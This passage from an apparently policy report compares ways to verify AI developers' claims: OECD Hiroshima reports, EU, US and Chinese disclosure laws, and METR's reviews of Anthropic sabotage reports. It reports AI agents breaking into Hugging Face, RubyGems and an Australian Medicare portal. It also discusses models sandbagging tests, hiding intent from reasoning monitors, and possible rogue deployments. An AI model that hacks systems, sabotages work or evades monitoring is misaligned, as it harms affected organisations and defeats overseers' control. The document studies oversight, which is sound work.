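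The host worries that such a device secretly stores or transmits the measurements, while the inspectors worry that a hidden switch makes it show green whatever is in the container. Letting one side supply the equipment would satisfy only that side, so designers have looked for devices that both can examine. For instance, they can build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The inspectors can also test the device on ordinary plutonium whose properties they know.

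The host will not normally let the inspectors take home the copy of the device that measured the secret object, because it might still contain data. The inspectors have to infer from the copies they did examine that this one had not been rigged. Simple electronics make that inference more reliable. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s. It has few enough parts for experts to check, and nobody at the time could have designed it to falsify a future weapons inspection.

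Even if the device works perfectly, a green light shows that a container holds enough weapons-grade plutonium, but it cannot show that the plutonium came from a warhead. To establish that, inspectors would need to follow the container from the missile onwards, using seals and cameras.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 after successful demonstrations, but the countries never put its model agreement into force. Russian and American laboratories continued to work on the equipment, and Britain and Norway later developed a device together. No arms control agreement is known to use an information barrier routinely. Part of the reason is that technical disputes remain, and part is that there has been little demand. The New START treaty, for example, limited deployed American and Russian warheads without requiring inspectors to confirm that each one was genuine.

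### Why model weights are different

An information barrier for AI could be a program that tests a secret model inside the developer's data centre and reports only whether the model passed. Reviewers would still have to trust the program, and they would need evidence that the developer had loaded the right model. Both problems also arose in the nuclear trials.

Accounting for the weights themselves would be much harder. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it behind, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so a stock count would show nothing missing. A developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a pocket-sized drive. Reviewers could compare two files and prove that they were identical, but they could not prove that no other copies existed.

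Plutonium also leaves evidence that its owner can't easily alter. Americium built up in North Korea's samples at a rate the country could not change, whereas an AI developer can edit the date on a file in seconds. The parts of an AI programme most like nuclear material are the chips, which inspectors can count and seal, and the electricity they use. Compute accounting, which tries to estimate how much training a set of chips has done, therefore has a better physical basis than any attempt to track models.

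## Voluntary public reports by AI developers: the Hiroshima Process framework

AI already has an international reporting scheme, but companies file the reports instead of governments, and nobody is responsible for checking their accuracy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, runs the scheme for the G7 group of large economies. A government writing a national AI report at short notice would probably start with reports like these, because some of its companies would already have written them.

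### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan and by the end of that year had produced a voluntary code of conduct. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as assessing risks and publicly reporting what their systems can and cannot do. In 2024, G7 governments asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The resulting reporting framework launched on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

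The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Among other things, companies report how they test a system before release, how they protect unreleased model weights, and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. They can answer most questions at any length. No question asks for a model's training compute or its score on any test. Before submitting the form, companies tick a box to confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

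OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They may ask for unpublished supporting information, and they can remove a company from the public list if it turns out to have given false information or acted against its own report. But nobody is assigned to look for such problems, so staff would probably have to learn about them from a journalist or an employee.

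The OECD also tells companies not to include confidential information in their reports, because it publishes them in full. This is a simple way to protect trade secrets, but it excludes much of the evidence that could show whether a company's claims are true.

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework, which replaces many of the open-ended questions with tick-boxes. It has separate guidance for companies that train models, companies that build applications on them, and companies that only use them. According to the OECD (2026), it also covers newer technology, such as AI agents.

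The tick-boxes in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* make answers easier to compare, but they can give less information than a written paragraph. Two companies can both tick "isolated and secure test environments" when one has cut its test computers off from the internet and the other has only put them behind a password. The new question about whether a national AI safety or security institute took part in testing is more useful, because the institute could confirm or deny the answer. The new questions on risk, security, transparency and governance still don't include one about training compute.

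### Who reports and who does not

The first round produced 25 reports, of which the OECD published 19 together in spring 2025. By 30 November 2026, it had published 35 more in the second round, 31 of them on a single day in October. Participation by some well-known developers was as follows:

| Developer | First round (2025) | Second round (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
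| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

The increase from 25 to 35 reports is weak evidence of better coverage of the most advanced models. Meta and xAI have not filed in either round. Many of the newcomers are small firms or organisations that mainly use AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, and a preparatory school in South Korea has filed in both rounds.

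No Chinese company has filed a report either. Participating organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles, and China meets none of these conditions.

Companies haven't always kept their promises to report. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named 55 organisations that had pledged to use it, but six months later only about 20 had a report on the list. Amazon and Mistral were among those missing from the list. The rules require a new report every 12 months and allow the OECD to delist companies that miss the deadline, but Amazon's October 2025 report was still on the website at the end of November 2026.

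### What three frontier developers wrote

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each filed a first-round report in April 2025. OpenAI and Google wrote detailed answers, while Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly directs readers to sections of the company's website. Anthropic can change that website at any time, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to tell what the company claimed in 2025.

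The reports contain little about training. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how OpenAI filters its data, for example by removing sites known for pirated content, but explains that the company discloses its data sources only "at a high level" because of trade secrets. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions publicly available sources and safety filtering.

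The companies report more about capability testing. OpenAI tests whether its models could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and whether they can act autonomously. If a model reaches "High" capability, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and at "Critical" it must have them before developing the model further. Google also sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and runs tests meant to show when a model may soon reach one. Because "critical" has a different meaning in each report, a government that counted "critical" models would be combining models judged by different standards.

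Both companies use outside testers. OpenAI names several, including the American and British government institutes and the independent organisations METR and Apollo. Google reports that external groups, including "a government body", designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5, and that some worked full-time while others spent one or two days a week. Google does not name these groups, so a reader would need its help to contact them, whereas a reader could ask METR directly whether it tested OpenAI's models.

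On safeguards, OpenAI lists strict limits on access to unreleased weights, an insider-threat team and an independent security audit at least once a year. Google describes filters and gradual releases, first to its own staff and then to trusted outside testers. These measures sound sensible, but the companies do not say how often the filters fail or what the auditors found.

Some of the statements are specific enough to check. OpenAI writes that before it launched GPT-4o, it worked with "more than 100 external red teamers, speaking a total of 45 different languages". (Red teamers try to make a model misbehave.) A reviewer could ask for the contracts and count them. Anthropic writes that it publishes a model or system card, or an addendum to one, with each release. That is even easier to check, because anyone can compare the releases with the documents.

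Other statements are too vague to be proved wrong. OpenAI writes that it tests models in "environments which meet high security standards", and Google writes of "appropriately secured environments". Neither statement refers to an outside standard that a reviewer could apply. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents built with OpenAI models is good evidence that the security was inadequate, but OpenAI could still argue that it had met its own standards.

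### What researchers found in the reports

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). It compares the organisations' accounts of their practices theme by theme. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. Many companies also said that European Union law had influenced how they manage AI.

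*Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD article on the first 19 reports, found that companies serving consumers often publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses tend to share such information privately with customers. It also found that disclosure about training data was inconsistent. It described secure testing environments as "standard" among participants, but this was based on the companies' own accounts. An analysis of unreviewed reports can make a claim look better established without adding evidence for it.

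Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. They reviewed the 24 submissions available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey results may not represent the AI field. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon by the time the study came out, but the study still criticised the reports.

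They found the submissions, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on its models. About a third relied heavily on links. Companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, even though they had more staff to write the answers.

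The claims were also hard to verify. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described their tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether organisations did something rather than how they did it or how well it worked.

Their recommendations include clearer guidance, more numbers, and a minimum level of detail for some answers. They also want companies to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what result. This would take little effort and would let readers distinguish a documented claim from one that rests only on the company's word. They suggest that governments encourage participation by considering the reports when buying AI systems or funding projects.

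Companies may resist anything that makes them easier to compare, and those with weak practices have a clear reason to do so. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports, but met with objections.

### An outside score for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks AI developers without needing their agreement. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A developer gets a point for each indicator if it has disclosed enough information.

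In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. Companies disclosed least about subjects such as training data and training compute. IBM has never filed a Hiroshima report, so participation in the framework is a poor indicator of a company's openness.

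The scoring is much stricter than the OECD's check for completeness. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI describes its training data as a mixture of public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The researchers gave this answer 0 on disclosure of how the data was acquired. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* also records a 0 for Google, which wrote that it used "most of these industry methods". Both answers would have passed the OECD's check because the companies had filled in the box.

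However, the index measures how much companies disclose, not whether the disclosures are true. A developer could gain a point by publishing a false compute figure.

### What self-reporting can and cannot support

Self-reporting takes few resources to run. The OECD can handle dozens of reports without assembling teams of experts, a task the Paris Agreement's secretariat has struggled with. Companies also join more readily when nobody will inspect them or publish their secrets. Some told the OECD that writing the report helped them sort out who was responsible for what. Over time, a common form could also lead companies to adopt shared terminology, which reviewers would need in any stricter system.

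Critics can also cite a developer's public promises when it appears to break them. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported that Google had committed to the G7 code but then released a leading model without a model card, a document describing the model's abilities and limits. Google later published a six-page card. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" and complained that it lacked important safety results. The criticism may have led Google to publish sooner, but the card was not thorough. The criticism also worked only because anyone could see that the card was missing, whereas a journalist could not have noticed in the same way that a test on biological weapons had gone badly.

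This is a serious limit, because false figures in other fields have often gone unnoticed for years when nobody had access to the records. Voluntary reporting also works worst for the companies that other governments may most want to know about, since they can simply decline to take part. (Some governments now require certain reports by law.)

Suppose Norland, the fictional state from earlier sections, based its national AI report entirely on submissions like these. The report could list the companies that had reported, the risks they said they tested for, and the outside testers they named. Other governments could follow the links to check that the published documents existed, and look for contradictions between this year's report and last year's. Some claims would therefore be consistent in the sense used earlier, but reviewers would not have documented or measured any of them.

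Norland's claim about its largest training run would have no support, because the form has no question about compute. Norland also claims that no model passes the biological-weapons threshold. The government could show that several companies had set their own thresholds, but not that these matched Norland's or that every model had stayed below them. It could establish no more about misuse filters than a Paris-style review would. If Norland's largest developer had declined to file, as Meta and xAI have, the government would have no report covering the models that might matter most.

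## Confidential reports that AI developers must give to governments

A government can only put in a national report what it knows about the companies on its territory. Under the Hiroshima framework, those companies decide what to reveal. The European Union, some American states and China now have laws that require companies to tell the authorities more, although the laws differ in how much unpublished evidence the authorities can see.

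### What the EU's AI Office can obtain

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide them. Under Article 53, each provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must include the number of parameters, the training data, the length of the training run and the training compute.

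Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run that the fictional Norland reported used 35 times as much compute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

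A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that has signed the code normally sends the AI Office a report on the model's capabilities, safeguards and safety test results. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company may publish a shortened version, but it can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

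Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Both still have to obey the Act, but Meta has to show its compliance in another way.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order companies to fix problems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

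The testing power goes well beyond anything in the Paris Agreement. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights, and to the computers that host it. It can ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers did, so the company cannot learn the test questions. If the AI Office used these powers, it could measure a model's capabilities instead of relying on the developer's records.

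The AI Office may not have enough people to do this often. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer or any other provider in the previous 12 months, which could narrow the choice.

### Who can see a company's secrets in Brussels

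Under Article 78 of the AI Act, everyone who applies the law must protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Officials may request only information they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts have the same duty of confidentiality, and the Commission checks their information security before appointing them.

In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and to supply a redacted version of the document, with a short description of each passage removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may assume that the document contains no confidential information. It can also reject a claim and publish the information, after giving the company at least a week's notice and a chance to object. By contrast, a country under Paris review makes the final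 decision on what is confidential.

A company that faces a fine also has a right to see the evidence against it, which could include documents from its competitors. The Commission therefore shows the unredacted file to a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company. They may not pass on what they read to the company, and must tell the Commission if they go to work for the company or a competitor within three years. In some cases they can read the documents only on the Commission's premises. An international AI review could use a similar arrangement to let a state's chosen experts challenge a finding without giving that state another country's secrets.

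### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the questions covered:

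- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside testers, and what they do with the testers' advice;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The EU sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the number but did not name the companies.

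The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and accounts differ on how binding they were. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes requests to model providers as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one would get a second request, and would risk a fine only if it ignored that too. False or misleading answers can also lead to fines, which makes an answer to the AI Office somewhat more credible than a ticked box on a Hiroshima form.

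The law's scope is also unclear. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, which the office found insufficient. The break-ins happened during tests, and the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

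Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act applies. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act could apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. That seems reasonable for an escape, but it would not help the AI Office learn about a dangerous model that stays inside the company. Even with excellent information about every model on sale in Europe, the office could still be unable to confirm a claim like Norland's that no model on its territory passes a biological-weapons threshold.

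Incident reports also depend on the company's own judgment, because the Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report after independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

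### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law does not require them to disclose the compute used in a training run.

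California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This addresses the gap in the EU's rules, since a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. But SB 53 gives officials no right to read the full assessment or test the model.

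Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, which is better than leaving an unexplained gap. They must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves evidence for any later investigation. However, the law does not set up a routine check on whether the redactions were justified.

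Only officials with a specific need to know can read the summaries of internal risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California can pass these incident reports to its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests, though the state will publish pooled summaries of incidents.

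New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who reads a developer's test records could raise a claim from self-reported to documented, but neither of the other two laws requires anyone to read those records.

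The federal government would find it awkward to base a national report on these laws. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell it about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press describes as a voluntary promise to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it has no legal force, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking any law. The auditor's work would help other countries only if it led to conclusions that the government could publish.

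### What Chinese developers file

Under rules from 2023, China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A national standard in force since November 2025 describes what to test. For example, developers need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk.

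Most of these risks concern banned political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights. A chatbot could pass the tests without anyone finding out whether it can help a user make a biological weapon. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not the full files.

Chinese officials can also ask for more information after a launch. Article 19 of the 2023 rules requires a company under inspection to explain the source, scale and types of its training data and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep state and commercial secrets confidential. The rules do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. China could therefore report reliably on how many public chatbots had registered, but it would learn little from these filings about its largest training run or most capable internal model. It may learn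 about those in other ways, such as from state-owned data centres.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later.

It is hard to find a law that clearly required OpenAI to report sooner:

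| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days after the company learns of it | Arguable |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury in certain cases, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer by a model | Usually 15 days after discovery | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
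| Australia's data breach rules | A breach likely to cause serious harm to the people whose data it exposes | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess it | Only to the organisation holding the data |

The EU code is the rule most likely to have required a report, since OpenAI has signed it. But the portal was in Australia, and whether the breach was serious may depend on what the files contained. If the agent was running in a pre-release test, the dispute over the research exemption would arise again. Even if the code applied, the report would have gone to Brussels, and the code does not require OpenAI to warn the government whose files its agent had opened.

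The Australian rules, by contrast, put the duty to report a breach on the agency that held the files, which could not report a breach it did not know about. The company that knew about the breach had no clear duty to tell Australia.

If both countries had written national AI reports in August, Australia would have left out the incident because nobody had told its government. The United States, where OpenAI is based, might have left it out for the same reason. Reviewers would then have found the two reports consistent, and neither government would have lied. In early August, even reviewers with full access to OpenAI's incident files might have found nothing, because the company may not yet have noticed the incident.

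Companies can report incidents faster. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's other break-ins before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An international agreement could require a developer to notify the affected government directly within a few days, even when the two are in different countries. National reports could also give the cutoff date for the government's information and list incidents from earlier reporting periods that came to light late. If the same developer kept appearing on that list, reviewers would have good reason to ask how it searches its logs.

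### Can governments show this material to foreign reviewers?

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Under such an agreement, the Commission could share a safety report with a Japanese regulator, for example. But an international review team like those under the Paris Agreement would consist of experts acting in a personal capacity and would not count as a foreign regulator. The EU would probably need a new legal basis to show them a developer's file.

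In the EU, the Commission's AI Office receives the safety reports on models with systemic risk, but a German national report would come from the German government. Germany might have to ask the Commission what its report could say about a model developed in Berlin.

In the United States, California's SB 53 does not include foreign governments or international organisations among the bodies that may receive incident reports. It does not provide for sharing the summaries of internal risk even with the bodies it lists. If the federal government did obtain a developer's secrets, the Trade Secrets Act would make it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without legal authorisation. Export controls could also restrict sharing, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export even within the United States.

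China's rules give its government more discretion. Its Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and exports of "important data" need a security assessment. The authorities could approve a transfer to reviewers, but they could also classify the material as a state secret, and outsiders would have little chance of challenging that decision.

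A company's consent would remove some of these obstacles. OpenAI could show its trade secrets to foreign reviewers under a contract, as some developers already do with outside testers. But it could not waive export controls or declassify government information. Companies with something to hide would also be the least likely to consent.

The chemical and nuclear treaties avoid this problem by giving international inspectors their own right to confidential information and a duty to protect it. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, and its members would have to change any domestic laws that conflict with it. Until then, a government could let its own regulator read the confidential material and share only the regulator's conclusions with other countries. Foreign reviewers could ask which documents the regulator had read and whether it had run its own tests, but they would have to trust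 its answers.

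## METR's reviews of unpublished company information

Few laws yet give outsiders a right to read an AI developer's internal records, but some developers have shown theirs voluntarily. The most thorough examples are reviews by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which are the closest the AI industry has come to confidential expert review. METR is an American non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Since 2025, its staff have read unpublished company documents, questioned employees, and published their conclusions without most of the details.

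### The first review of Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions they take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide flaws in code for a future model to exploit. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR officially began its review on 20 August and published it on 28 October.

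Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full report alongside the version it planned to publish. It also shared a critique by its own staff, samples of test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. The two sides exchanged questions and answers in a chat channel and on calls.

METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions on which its conclusions would depend. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included the following:

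- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test.
- METR had good enough access to the model to match the best performance that Anthropic had seen.

A checklist like this makes it harder to mislead reviewers by omission. A developer that fails to mention a special tool that makes its model more capable can later call this an oversight, but not if it has confirmed in writing that no such tool exists. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR has published the ten assumptions but not the answers.

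To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing the review, and that employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence, especially if the employees most willing to talk are also the most loyal.

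The checklist did expose one mistake. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitoring depends partly on reading that text. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first indicated its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone, so even an honest written assurance from a developer can be wrong.

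METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that the model might be able to reason about simple harmful actions without writing anything down. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by changing its report, but the numbers are only a rough measure of improvement because some issues in the final list were new and the company had dealt with others in conversation.

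### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. They covered how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR applied four tests:

| Test | Question | METR's answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did the company remove, and how much? | Relatively small technical passages, all marked in the text |
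| Justification | Are the company's public reasons correct? | Yes: some details were commercially sensitive and others could help people misuse a model |
| Balance | Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes |
| Materiality | Do the missing passages affect the reviewer's view of the report's claims? | Only those on compute and on the differences between models |

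The material passages gave an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. These details mattered because Anthropic's argument depended partly on the new models being similar to older ones that had caused no serious harm. METR thought the company was right to withhold the details but recommended that it summarise them. The published report says that METR saw the compute estimate.

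The materiality test would be especially useful for national AI reports because a reviewer who has read the missing text can tell readers whether it is a harmless trade secret or the weakest part of the argument. Paris Agreement reviewers could do the same for figures that countries mark as confidential, without revealing the figures.

However, the tests cover only what a company wrote in its report and then removed. In a later review, METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published information it had shared only in private messages. A company could therefore avoid the tests by leaving an awkward fact out of the report altogether and telling reviewers about it separately.

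### What METR took on trust

METR learned how Anthropic had estimated effective compute, but it could not directly verify the estimates. It also relied on the company's statement that no employee had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage. Anthropic supplied nearly all the unpublished evidence, and METR had no right to search the company's computers for more.

When METR published the review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many claims and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. METR's checks are better at finding mistakes than lies, because a dishonest company could choose which test results to share, prepare its volunteers for their interviews, or interpret each question narrowly.

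In the terms of this report, most of Anthropic's claims were at best documented. But METR had itself measured how well the models performed on long software tasks, which gave it some independent basis for agreeing that Opus 4 was still unreliable at complicated work.

### Two more reviews of Anthropic in 2026

METR used the same method for Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR accepted all five, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It also noted that one of the four passages withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property.

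METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers made it less worried. In one case, Anthropic admitted that a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed had problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model but slightly more concerned that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors. METR labelled several issues as "resolved by private correspondence", so readers at least know that the reviewers relied on information the public cannot see.

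Anyone could have made one of METR's best criticisms by comparing two public documents. Anthropic's report stated that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But the company's published description of the model showed that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

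After reading METR's first draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR published reviews of both versions of the report, and METR (2026) recommends the review of the original. This is sensible because a reader who saw only the later review would not know how much help the company had needed. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, countries comment on a draft and the UN secretariat publishes only the final review.

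In May 2026, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. This time METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, since the report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the public record since the model's release gave no sign that the model could automate research in an important field. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is of limited help in judging what Anthropic left out, because METR says it did not consider whether the company was right to exclude some unpublished evidence.

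Both 2026 reviews therefore depended partly on the model already being in public use. METR wrote in March that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been available for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers would not have this evidence for a model that a company uses only internally, and other governments may worry most about such models.

### One report on four companies

The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It dealt with the AI agents that each company was using internally in February and March, instead of a single model at the time of its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes four steps:

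1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

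METR therefore decided its own conclusions but needed the companies' permission to release their secrets. In the March review, by contrast, Anthropic had the right to block publication entirely, though it did not use it.

METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence for this judgment, including six sets of standard tests, eight tasks that were more open-ended, and incidents that companies had reported privately. METR measured the agents' abilities itself, but relied on the companies for much of its information about how they monitored the agents.

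The main finding is also an example of aggregated disclosure, since it covers the four companies as a group. METR let them redact or anonymise their information and tried not to invite comparisons between them. This probably made it easier for competitors to take part, but it also makes it hard for readers to tell whose agents posed the greatest risk.

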